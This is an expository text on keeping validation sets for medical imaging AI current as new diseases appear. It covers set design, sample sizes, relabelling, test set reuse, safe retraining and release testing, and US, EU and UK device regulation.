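Using a fresh set for every test would keep the mix of diseases up to date, but the scores would be hard to compare. Suppose a developer tests version 1 on 139 diseased patients from last year and version 2 on 139 from this year. Version 1 flags 120 (86.3%) and version 2 flags 128 (92.1%). The 5.8-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error for comparing two sets this size is about 7.3 points. This year's patients may also have been sicker, with disease that was easier to see.

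If both versions run on the same 139 patients, the developer can compare them case by case. Suppose version 2 finds nine patients whom version 1 missed and misses one whom version 1 found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the evidence is much stronger than before, even though the totals are the same.

Constant replacement is also expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* gives a formula for the total number of test cases when every version gets a new set. In full, the source is *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), and the formula is:

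total cases = T × ln(2T ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

T is the number of versions, ε is the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ is the accepted chance that any score is off by more than ε. For ten versions, an error of 5 points and a chance of 5%, the total is about 12,000 cases, or 1,200 per version. If the score is a sensitivity, all 12,000 must be patients with the disease. The formula is cautious because it covers the worst case, but even with a less cautious one, ten new sets would need roughly ten times as many patients as one.

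### A set in four parts

A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by dividing the validation set.

| Part | Contents | How it changes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | Healthy patients and patients with familiar diseases | Cases stay the same, though labels may change | Comparing versions over several years |
| Rolling sample | Randomly chosen recent patients | New patients replace the oldest | Estimating today's performance and mix of diseases |
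| Targeted set | Rare, dangerous and new diseases | Grows as confirmed cases arrive | Checking each disease separately |
| Sealed set | A mixture of all these cases, hidden from the developers | The custodian adds new batches | Release decisions only |

Each part has some precedent, but the combination is a proposal. No regulator or professional body seems to have published it as a standard, and nobody seems to have tested whether it exposes more false normals than a single set refreshed once a year.

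Machine learning researchers routinely freeze test sets, comparing programs on the same public images for years. Medical competitions do something similar with labels. Dong and colleagues kept 20 of the 30 trained findings in CXR-LT 2026 from earlier editions so that results would be comparable over time. But the 2024 edition used films from a different collection, so a change in scores could still be due to the change in films.

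Regulatory guidance supports using a targeted set. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains that, for certain kinds of detection software, the test data must include enough cases from important groups, including patients who also have other diseases, to estimate performance in each group. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises the same guidance as recommending stress tests on enriched data without overrepresenting particular subsets. A set in which 40% of cases are rare diseases is useful for checking performance on each disease, but the average across the set doesn't estimate performance in any real hospital.

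Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films cleared by software. This would supply part of the rolling sample, which also needs films the software flagged. For models that read patients' records, each record in the sample must end at the point when the model would have been used. Mirugwe cites a widely used sepsis model that reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model had only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it had only the data from before they ordered a blood culture. A test set built from complete records would have kept producing the 87% figure.

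The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a joint project that three American professional bodies founded in August 2020 to support AI research on COVID-19, keeps a large sealed set. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how it releases about 80% of its images to the public and withholds the other 20%. A developer submits a finished algorithm for a specific task, and MIDRC tests it on a suitable sample of the withheld images without giving the developer access. By September 2023, according to MIDRC (2023), the sealed collection held more than 29,000 imaging studies, and one aim was to make validation for FDA submissions easier.

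Few hospitals could maintain all four parts alone. The manufacturer, or preferably an independent body, could hold the core and the sealed set. Each hospital could keep a rolling sample of its own patients and send confirmed rare cases to a shared targeted set.

### When to change it, and who decides

Scheduled reviews keep the validation set from being forgotten, but a new disease can appear between them, so the custodian also needs to review the set when certain events occur. The intervals below are a proposal that a hospital can adjust.

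| Trigger | What the custodian does |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Adds new random patients to the rolling sample and removes those older than a year |
| Every year | Compares the set with the coverage table of expected diseases and adds cases to the sealed set |
| A public-health alert or new diagnosis code | Opens an entry in the targeted set and starts collecting confirmed cases |
| A revised disease classification | Relabels every affected case |
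| A new scanner or treatment | Collects cases from it and reports them separately |
| A confirmed false normal from an unlisted disease | Adds the case and searches for similar ones |

The people who build the model shouldn't choose the cases that test it. They can suggest diseases, but a clinician who knows the disease should confirm each diagnosis. A custodian outside the development team should add the case before anyone runs the model on it.

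Cases that were found because the model missed them need to be marked as such in the validation set. If doctors report seven patients with a new disease because the model called them normal, its sensitivity on those seven is necessarily zero. These cases are useful for testing the next version, but estimating the current version's sensitivity requires patients whom doctors found independently of the model, for example through a laboratory test.

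Removing cases is even easier to get wrong. Suppose the model misses 14 of 139 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 89.9%. Someone reviews the misses and removes five whose films they judge too poor to be fair tests. The sensitivity rises to 93.3% (125 of 134), although the model hasn't changed. To prevent this, whoever judges film quality should apply the same written rule to all 139 films without seeing the model's answers. Good reasons for removal include a duplicate, a film filed under the wrong patient, and a film from a type of scanner that hospitals no longer use. If the custodian removes a case from the frozen core, every earlier version of the model needs to be rescored without it, or the old and new scores won't be comparable.

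### Labels for a disease that is still being defined

When a disease is new, doctors may not agree on what counts as a case. In the Daegu study of COVID-19, the software had 8 false normals if the disease was defined as pneumonia and 94 if it was defined as infection with the virus. The validation set should therefore hold the evidence for each case as well as its label: test results with their dates, any later scans, and each reader's opinion. The custodian can then apply a later definition without tracing the patient.

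Until the definition settles, the custodian can grade cases as confirmed, probable or possible and report results for more than one grade. Suppose the model flags 10 of 12 confirmed cases and 4 of 16 probable ones. Its sensitivity is 83% for confirmed cases but 50% for both groups together. The 83% may be too high, because doctors often test the sickest patients first, and the 50% may be too low, because some patients graded as probable may not have the disease.

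Where no laboratory test exists, expert agreement may have to serve as the reference standard. For part of the CXR-LT 2026 test set, Dong and colleagues had two radiologists independently examine 159 candidate films for six rare findings. Both saw at least one of the findings on 30 films, and they disagreed about 53. A third radiologist, with 21 years' experience, confirmed 49 of the 53, which brought the set to 79 films. If the team had kept only the 30 undisputed films, the set would probably have contained mainly obvious cases. But 62% of the final films were included on a two-to-one vote, so some of the labels may be wrong.

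A disease can also get a new definition years after it enters the set. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the consequences of changing the reference standard among the gaps in current knowledge, so there is no official method to follow. How to update the set depends on what has changed. For a new name or a merger of two diseases, a table that matches old labels to new ones is enough, such as the one used for the CXR-LT 2026 training labels.

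When a revision splits a diagnosis, relabelling each case requires evidence about that patient. Suppose the set contains 100 brain tumours labelled "glioblastoma" before the 2021 revision. According to the records, 80 lack the IDH mutation and keep the name, 8 have it and become astrocytomas, and 12 were never tested for it. The custodian should label those 12 "unknown". If the model labels all 100 tumours glioblastoma, between 80 and 92 of its answers are correct. The 12 untested cases can still be used in full to test only whether the model detects a tumour.

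Relabelling can look like a change in the model. Suppose the old version scored 91% with the old labels and the new version scores 90% with the new ones. If the old version scores only 86% with the new labels, relabelling lowered the score by five points and the update raised it by four, even though the new version seems slightly worse. The developer can check this without rerunning the old version, by scoring its saved answers against the new labels.

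### Version records and separate patients

That comparison is possible only if nobody has overwritten the old labels, so the custodian keeps every earlier version of the validation set, along with the reason for each change. Adding, removing or relabelling even one case creates a new version. Each result needs a record of the model version, operating threshold, validation set version, label version and list of cases, with an entry such as "sensitivity 91%, model 3.2, threshold 15, core 1.0, labels 2".

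The custodian also has to keep the patients in the validation set out of the training data, and this gets harder as both collections grow. A patient whose January film is in the validation set may come back in June. If the June film goes into training, the model may learn to recognise that patient's old scar or pacemaker instead of the disease. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes a procedure that prevents this:

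1. Compare each patient in a new batch with all earlier batches. If the patient is already in the open or the sealed collection, the new images go to the same one.
2. Sort the remaining patients by hospital, type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity.
3. Within each resulting group, randomly assign about 80% of patients to the open collection and 20% to the sealed one.

The first step relies on patient ID numbers, so it will miss someone who has different numbers at two hospitals. It also has to cover every source of training data. The radiologist-checked test films in CXR-LT 2026 came from a subset of the same collection as the training films, so the organisers removed both patient and examination overlaps.

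The sorting in step 2 is meant to make the two collections alike. The MIDRC team tested it by splitting 5,000 patients 2,000 times. It gave a more even split than plain random assignment for most groups, but not for very small ones, such as the 17 patients who were American Indian or Alaska Native. Patients with a rare disease could also be split unevenly, because they are few and COVID-19 is the only disease among the sorting variables. If a batch contains 12 patients with a rare disease, the sealed collection will get two or three of them on average and none about 7% of the time, so someone has to assign such patients deliberately.

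### How many cases each part needs

The number of diseased patients needed depends on the expected sensitivity *S* and the acceptable margin of error *m*:

patients needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ m²

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. The table uses an expected sensitivity of 90% and shows how many films a random search would have to cover.

| Margin of error | Diseased patients | Films if 10% have the disease | Films if 0.5% have it |
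|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 7,000 |
| 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 27,800 |
| 3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 77,000 |

If 10% of all patients are diseased, a rolling sample of 27 films a week would include about 140 diseased patients a year, but only about seven with a disease that occurs in 0.5% of patients. The targeted set is meant to supply more cases of such rare diseases. A hospital that takes 500 films a day would see 35 patients with that disease in two weeks and 139 in eight, if doctors recognise and confirm every case.

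The numbers apply to each disease separately, so 139 patients with assorted diseases give a margin of 5 points only for the average across those diseases. The formula also understates the margin of error for small samples. If the model flags 32 of 35 patients, the exact 95% interval is 77% to 98%, and the lower end is 14 points below the estimate. When the model misses nobody, it is better to use the bound for zero misses.

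The table's figure of 139 happens to match one in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of published validation studies by Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), but theirs comes from a different calculation. They calculated that a study needs 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 95% in one sex and 85% in the other. A developer who wants to compare an old and a new form of a disease should use their calculation.

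### When there are only a dozen confirmed cases

At the start of an outbreak, the hospital may have 12 confirmed patients. If the model flags five of them, its sensitivity is between 15% and 72%, a range too wide to show whether an update has fixed the problem. Using all 12 for testing at first makes sense because 12 films would add little to most training sets, and once the developers have trained on them, no unused cases are left to show whether the training worked.

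The best way to get more is to pool cases between hospitals. Three hospitals with 12 patients each have 36, just over the number for a margin of 10 points, and 12 such hospitals have 144. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, though, which reduces the information they provide:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of patients, m is the number per hospital, and ρ is the correlation between patients at the same hospital in whether the model flags them. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 144 patients give about as much precision as 93 independent patients. Each hospital also has to contribute patients without the disease from the same weeks and machines. If privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing images, each can run the model and send only the counts.

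Experts can also select cases from old records, teaching collections or published reports. This is quick, but experts tend to choose clear examples. Suppose the model detects 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, and the experts pick ten severe cases and two mild ones. The model's expected sensitivity on those 12 cases is 80%, but if half of all patients have mild disease, its true sensitivity is 60%. Recording the severity of each case lets the custodian correct for this by reweighting, although two mild cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity to mild disease reliably.

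Synthetic images are the third option. A program can generate new films that resemble the 12 real ones, or paste a lesion into a healthy film. FDA (2024) lists using synthetic data to make up for imperfect patient datasets among its research priorities. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes DRAGen, a tool for estimating how well a model will generalise. One paper listed with it is about making a limited test set more varied to predict how a model will behave on groups the set doesn't represent.

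Synthetic images don't add new patients to a validation set. A generator trained on 12 cases can't be relied on to show a form of the disease that none of the 12 had. Generating a thousand images from those cases doesn't narrow the interval of 15% to 72%, because the sample is still 12 people. The generated films may also contain faint artefacts that make them easier to tell from healthy ones. Synthetic images are more useful for finding a model's limits. For example, a developer can paste in the same lesion at ten different sizes and see at which size the model stops flagging it. If the model fails on such images, the developer has reason to look for similar real cases. Success is only weak evidence that the model will find the disease in patients.

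### How repeated testing inflates a score

Each time developers see a test score, they learn something about the test set. If they test 20 versions of a model on the same 139 patients, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%, some will score higher by luck. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will typically score between 94% and 95%, so developers who release that version and quote its score will overstate its sensitivity by more than four points. Real versions of one model share many errors, which makes the overstatement smaller.

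The problem gets worse when each version depends on the results of earlier ones. Developers who keep every change that raises the score will collect changes that happen to suit those 139 patients. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that adapting to earlier results makes the guarantee on a test score exponentially weaker in the number of versions.

FDA researchers have studied test set reuse in medical software, where good test sets are small and hard to replace. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) uses simulations to show that a model can overfit a test set even when the developer sees only one overall score. The FDA also describes a later experiment in which researchers repeatedly modified five kinds of algorithm and tested each version on the same small set. The measured AUC rose well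 above the true AUC.

Experience with large public test sets is more reassuring. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have published hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. When other researchers collected new test images in the same way, the best models still did fairly well. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that scores generally fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, with little or no sign of overfitting from reuse.

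This doesn't settle the question for hospitals. The random error in a score based on 50,000 images is about 19 times smaller than in one based on 139, so luck can raise the score much less. Hospitals also need the score itself to be right, because they use it to estimate how many patients the model will miss, and those scores fell even though the ranking held. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends looking at the test set as rarely as possible and taking the most care when the stakes are high and the set is small, which is good advice for medicine.

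Developers can enforce that restraint by restricting access to the test data. According to DiMe, the FDA expects firewalls and audit trails for test sets that developers reuse. The audit trail shows how often someone has consulted the set, which readers need to know to judge the score.

Another remedy is to limit what developers can learn about individual test cases. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, does this by comparing the model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test score with random noise added. In simulations by Gossmann and colleagues, Thresholdout substantially reduced overfitting but made the scores slightly less certain.

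Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that the mathematical guarantees behind such methods require very large test sets. Four of the six authors work at the FDA. For small medical sets, the team proposes revealing only whether an update has passed. Even that reveals some information, because the developer may propose a different next version after a pass than after a failure. Five successive updates could lead to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different tests. To keep the overall risk of approving a bad update at 5%, the simplest correction divides that 5% by 31, so each update has to pass at a significance level of 0.16%, and many good updates would fail.

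Feng and colleagues recover some of that lost power by moving an update's share of the 5% to later tests if the update passes. A developer who expects every update to pass can assign the full 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each success, but has none left after the first failure. Their more elaborate versions also account for successive updates making similar errors. In their experiments, these methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

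A pass can depend on several conditions. For the model with the new disease, the custodian could require that the update detect more patients with that disease and lose no more than two points on the other diseases. The custodian has to set these conditions before the test.

These methods do not keep the test set current. The calculation by Feng and colleagues assumes that the test cases come from the population in which doctors will use the model, so it protects against a model that has adapted to the test set but not against an outdated test set. If the sealed set predates the new disease, updates would still pass with a well-controlled error rate even though no case in the set has the disease. The custodian therefore has to add recent cases to the sealed set and can move its older cases to the open parts, where developers may examine them.

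### What published validation studies report

Most buyers have to rely on published studies. The broadest recent review, by Walston and colleagues, found 545 studies of commercial radiology AI published from 2010 to November 2024, covering 252 products. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave patient numbers by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the model's results for the same groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to give results by group.

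The review covers only demographic groups. The team didn't count the studies that dated their images or reported results separately for each disease, so the figure of 77 isn't evidence about either practice. Some other findings do bear on whether validation is current. For 135 of the 252 products, the team found only one study, and a single study can't show how performance has changed since. In 269 of the 545 studies, at least one author had a direct relationship with the manufacturer.

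The supplement by Walston and colleagues contains a formula that works for diseases as well as demographic groups. It gives the lowest sensitivity that an overall figure could hide in a group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ share of the group

Lunit INSIGHT CXR had an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies that reported one. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66% if every miss had been in a woman. For a disease that makes up a tenth of diseased patients, sensitivity could be as low as 35% when overall sensitivity is 93.5%, and zero when overall sensitivity is 90%.

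Official product information can be just as limited. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Three had results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* reports that a growing share of products in Europe have peer-reviewed evidence, but few studies examine whether patients benefit.

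No review seems to have tallied the ages of test images or the diseases the patients had. Before buying, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the dates of the first and last test images, and for the number of patients and the sensitivity for each disease. It can then use the disease figures to reweight the results to match the mix of diseases among its own patients. If the test set has no cases of a disease that the hospital's doctors see every week, the published sensitivity doesn't apply to patients with that disease.

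## Updating, restricting or withdrawing a model once a gap is found

A hospital may find that a model it uses reports patients with some disease as normal. The staff then have to estimate the harm, warn the people who rely on the results, and decide how to use the model until a better version arrives.

### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

serious harm per month = examinations per month × frequency of the disease × miss rate × added risk from the delay

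The hospital in the monitoring example takes 500 chest films a day. A new disease occurs in 0.5% of its patients, and the model reports 70% of their films as normal. Suppose the software issues normal reports without a radiologist. In 30 days it processes 15,000 films and wrongly clears 52.5 patients (15,000 × 0.5% × 70%). If they start treatment ten days late on average, and each day adds one percentage point to the risk of a serious complication, the gap causes about 5.3 serious complications a month.

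Based on only the first ten confirmed patients, the miss rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would mean 2.6 to 7.0 complications a month. Even the lower figure justifies acting before more data arrive. The effect of the delay is often harder to estimate than the miss rate. For an infectious disease, the hospital also has to count the people that untreated patients infect.

The harm is much smaller where a radiologist reads every film on the same day.

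### Warning users

The warning should go out before the estimate is finished. It should include the disease, the software version, the affected results and instructions for doctors, for example: "Version 3.2 does not detect this disease. A normal result does not rule it out. If the patient has a fever and low oxygen, ask a radiologist to read the film." The hospital also has to tell the manufacturer, which can warn other hospitals.

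Radiologists also need to review patients whom the software has already cleared. If the disease has been present for 30 days, the software has cleared about 9,000 films in that time. Re-reading them all at two minutes each would take 300 hours, so radiologists should start with patients whose records show symptoms of the disease.

### Choosing a response

The table compares the options for this hospital, using made-up figures. In this example, a notice prompts doctors to catch 40% of the missed patients in time. The emergency department sees 80% of the patients with the disease, and the software clears 60 of the department's films a day. Radiologists recognise the disease on 90% of the films they read, and a retrained version of the software would miss 20% of patients with it.

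| Response | Patients still missed per month | Serious complications per month | Extra films read per day | Extra reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.5 | 5.3 | 0 | None |
| Continued use with a notice | 31.5 | 3.2 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| Narrower use, with radiologists reading all emergency films | 14.7 | 1.5 | 60 | 2 hours |
| Radiologists reading all normals | 5.3 | 0.5 | 300 | 10 hours |
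| Retrained version, once it is ready | 15.0 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 minutes |

Having radiologists read the emergency films prevents one complication for about every 480 extra films read. Extending this to all the other films the software marks as normal prevents one for about every 7,600. If the department can't spare ten hours a day, those readings will delay other patients' reports and could do more harm than they prevent. This hospital could reasonably stop the software from clearing emergency films today, send the notice, and wait for the retrained version.

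A more dangerous disease would change that choice. If each day of delay added five percentage points of risk instead of one, narrower use would still leave 7.4 complications a month, compared with 2.6 if radiologists read every film reported as normal. The hospital would have good reason to free up the ten hours, perhaps by postponing less urgent work. A detector for unfamiliar films could reduce the reading, but only if it flags films from most of the confirmed patients.

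Withdrawing the software would add the same 300 films a day to radiologists' workload, because they already read the ones it flags. They would also lose its help with the diseases it does detect. Withdrawal therefore makes sense mainly when the scores do harm, for example because readers keep trusting low scores despite the warning, or when the software also fails on diseases it is supposed to cover.

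The hospital can restrict its own use of the software immediately, but only the manufacturer can change the model or its official intended use. Whoever imposes a restriction should write down the conditions for lifting it, or it may lapse once people stop worrying about the disease.

### Three ways to retrain

A developer can add an output for the new disease, add a general output for "other abnormality", or retrain the whole network.

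A new output for the missed disease gives doctors its name, which is useful if the name changes the treatment. Adding one requires labelled images with and without the disease. For a new infection, images from before it existed are safe to use as negatives. For a condition that existed but wasn't labelled, such as a broken rib, the developer first has to find and relabel the old "negatives" that show it.

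The quickest way to add an output for a new disease is to freeze the rest of the network and train only the new final step, which leaves the old scores unchanged. This works only if the existing features respond to the new disease. In *CheXseen*, classifiers using features from a network trained without six diseases detected those diseases almost as well as classifiers using features from a network trained on all of them. But the existing features may contain nothing useful for detecting a hairline fracture.

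An "other abnormality" output is trained on every film that a radiologist called abnormal for a reason outside the label set. It might also detect the next unlisted disease, as a similar approach did to some extent in Google's skin model, but the doctor learns only that something looks wrong.

Full retraining starts again with the old and new images together, so the network can learn the features needed to recognise the new disease. It takes the most work because every old score may change, so the developer has to reset the thresholds and repeat all the tests. It also requires the original training images, which the developer may no longer have permission to use.

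### Why adding a disease can make old results worse

Continuing to train the existing network on only the new cases takes less computation than full retraining, but it often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty for errors on the current images. If none of those images shows an old disease, training does not penalise the network for getting that disease wrong.

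Suppose a developer continues training a chest X-ray model on 500 films of a new disease, none of which shows a pleural effusion. Lowering the constant in the effusion output reduces the training penalty on all 500 films. If the constant falls by 2, a film that does show an effusion and previously had a logit of 0 now has a logit of −2. Its score drops from 50% to 12%, below the 15% threshold, so the model no longer reports the effusion.

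In a softmax model, adding a class can also lower the scores of the existing classes, because all the scores must sum to 100%. Suppose a film showing ordinary pneumonia has logits of 1.5 for pneumonia, 0.5 for normal and −1.0 for effusion, which give pneumonia a score of 69%. If the developer adds a COVID-19 class and the film's logit for it is 1.4, the score for pneumonia falls to 42%, even though the other three logits are unchanged.

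Developers usually guard against forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier diseases during retraining, by mixing old images into every round of training. A developer who no longer has those images can instead penalise the network when its scores for the earlier diseases move away from the previous version's, but this preserves the earlier behaviour only to the extent that the available images test it.

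An update can make a model less accurate on the diseases it already covers, even without forgetting. The *CheXseen* network detected three diseases less well when it was also trained on six others, and Google's skin model lost accuracy on common conditions when its training put too much weight on telling them from rare ones. Neither experiment added a disease to a finished model, but both suggest that a network's tasks can interfere with each other even when all the images are available for training.

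### A release test

An update should therefore pass a test on the new disease and on every old one. The developer runs both versions on the same patients, at the thresholds hospitals will use, and counts a patient as found if the model flags anything. For each disease:

change in sensitivity = (b − c) ÷ n

worst plausible change = (b − c) ÷ n − 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of patients with the disease, *b* the number found only by the new version, and *c* the number found only by the old one. The second formula gives an approximate one-sided 95% bound, which is rough when the versions disagree on only a few patients.

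Suppose the custodian of the validation set requires an updated model to gain more than 20 points on the new disease and lose no more than 3 points on any old one, even in the worst plausible case.

| Disease | Patients | Found only by new version | Found only by old version | Change (points) | Worst plausible change (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disease | 60 | 27 | 1 | +43.3 | +32.1 | Pass |
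| Pleural effusion | 400 | 8 | 12 | −1.0 | −2.8 | Pass |
| Pneumothorax | 100 | 2 | 3 | −1.0 | −4.7 | Fail |
| Lung nodule | 400 | 4 | 20 | −4.0 | −6.0 | Fail |

The two failures need different remedies. The update seems to miss more nodules, so the developer has to fix it. For pneumothorax, there are too few patients to rule out a serious loss, but about 340 would be enough if the pattern of results stayed the same. Overall sensitivity would have hidden both problems because it rises by half a percentage point across all 960 patients.

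The test also needs a limit on false positives among healthy patients, since a version that flagged everyone would pass the test for every disease. The 3-point margin is only an example, and it should be tighter for diseases that are dangerous to miss. Requiring a pass on every disease also blocks some good updates. If an update has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing them all. Adding more test cases can reduce this problem without weakening the test.

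### The rules in the United States

A manufacturer may also need a regulator's permission to release an update that passes. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), which compares the device with one already on sale. The regulation quoted in the FDA's guidance on device changes requires a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The FDA's examples for software include changes that significantly affect clinical functionality, which would usually cover adding a disease to the model's outputs.

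A manufacturer can get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says the plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The plan is optional, but if a manufacturer has one and departs from it, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, according to the FDA (2024), and selling it would be illegal.

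In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and should generally stay within its indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients the device is for. Retraining to improve performance on the intended patients can qualify, so better detection of a hidden subclass, such as pneumothorax without a chest drain, could fit.

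Adding a disease outside the label set usually would not fit within a predetermined change control plan, because it changes the indications. Whether it also changes the intended use depends on how broadly the manufacturer worded the original purpose. A plan also has to list specific changes, and nobody can specify a disease that has not yet appeared.

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn about, but they seem to have no general duty to search for diseases their models weren't trained on. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* asks for comments on how to monitor AI devices in use and states that it doesn't set out the agency's expectations.

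In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. It also notes that a device with open-ended inputs and variable outputs is harder to confine to an intended use. An image-text model that lets users type in any disease would raise that problem.

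### The rules in the European Union

The European Union's main law on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and promotional material. Adding a disease to those the manufacturer says the device can detect therefore extends the intended purpose. For most diagnostic AI, an independent assessor called a notified body has to approve such a change first.

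The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on how their devices perform and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Its definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer. A false normal could therefore qualify as an incident if the instructions didn't make the software's limits clear, even if the software worked as designed. But the regulation doesn't specifically require manufacturers to look for diseases outside the label set.

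The AI Act comes closer to such a duty. It requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, identify relevant data gaps and monitor the system in use. But if a product is sold to detect ten findings, its intended purpose may limit the search for gaps to those ten.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The duties will now apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection.

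Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the new requirements will apply to systems already on the market by that date only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the regulation doesn't clarify what counts as substantial. Adding a disease might well count. If so, a manufacturer could avoid the new duties by leaving open a coverage gap that patients need closed.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

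In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. As in the European Union, the manufacturer defines the device's purpose, so claiming that it detects another disease extends that purpose. Manufacturers seem to have no specific duty here either to search for diseases their models were not trained on.

The system is about to change. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission on AI in healthcare, which made 44 recommendations in September 2026. The government accepted them all on 6 October, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this did not immediately change the law.

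Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes one recommendation to introduce change control plans like the FDA's, with limits on the scope of planned changes, and another to improve the reporting and sharing of safety information. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* adds that the regulator could withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively. A coverage gap would be hard to judge by that test, because a frozen model still does what it did when the regulator approved it, even though the diseases among patients have changed.

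### What recalls and incident reports show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. That category is much broader than disease reported as normal, so the study can't show how many recalls involved a disease the model hadn't been trained on.

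*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports about machine learning devices in the FDA's public database. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Staff can see a blurred image or a failed transfer straight away, so they are more likely to report such problems. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports.

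A false normal reaches such a database only if the patient later receives the correct diagnosis and somebody connects it with the earlier film and looks up what the software reported. That person must also regard the result as a device problem, even though software without a label for the disease has worked as designed. A recall is also unlikely to start on its own, because manufacturers usually recall a product when it fails to meet its specification, and the specification may never have included the disease.

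Doctors may not know where to send a report either. The MHRA commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* lists among its findings that many clinicians don't know they can report AI problems through the Yellow Card scheme, the British system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. A database with no reports of a missed disease is therefore very weak evidence that a model detects it.

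### Should a narrow tool answer for diseases outside its list?

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that regulators and buyers should judge a tool on its stated purpose. A program that detects pneumothorax well can save lives even if it detects nothing else. Radiologists recognise thousands of findings, more than any developer could cover, and if manufacturers were held responsible for missing any of them, they might stop selling useful narrow tools.

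*Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the British technology trade body techUK, supports focusing regulation on a product's specific medical functions. It also reports that two-thirds of industry respondents to the call for evidence said current rules restrict innovation. Neither point is directly about false normals.

Doctors don't use the output as narrowly as the manufacturer defines it. "No finding" on a chest X-ray looks like a radiologist's verdict on the whole film, whereas a pregnancy test doesn't look like a general health check. In one study, readers spent less time on films where the software found nothing. A manual that lists the ten findings the software covers does little to help a doctor who sees only the word "normal".

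European device law partly supports this reply. It requires manufacturers who follow up a device in clinical use to look for systematic misuse and check that the intended purpose is still correct. If doctors routinely treat "no finding" as "healthy", even when the instructions warn them not to, the manufacturer has reason to investigate.

The manufacturers' argument is strongest for a tool that gives a specific output, such as "no pneumothorax detected", on a film that a radiologist will also read. It is much weaker for software that clears films without human review. The stated purpose of that software is to identify normal films, so any disease visible on the film is relevant to whether it worked. The man with the broken rib could therefore fairly complain about software that sent his doctor a normal report, though not about a pneumothorax detector.

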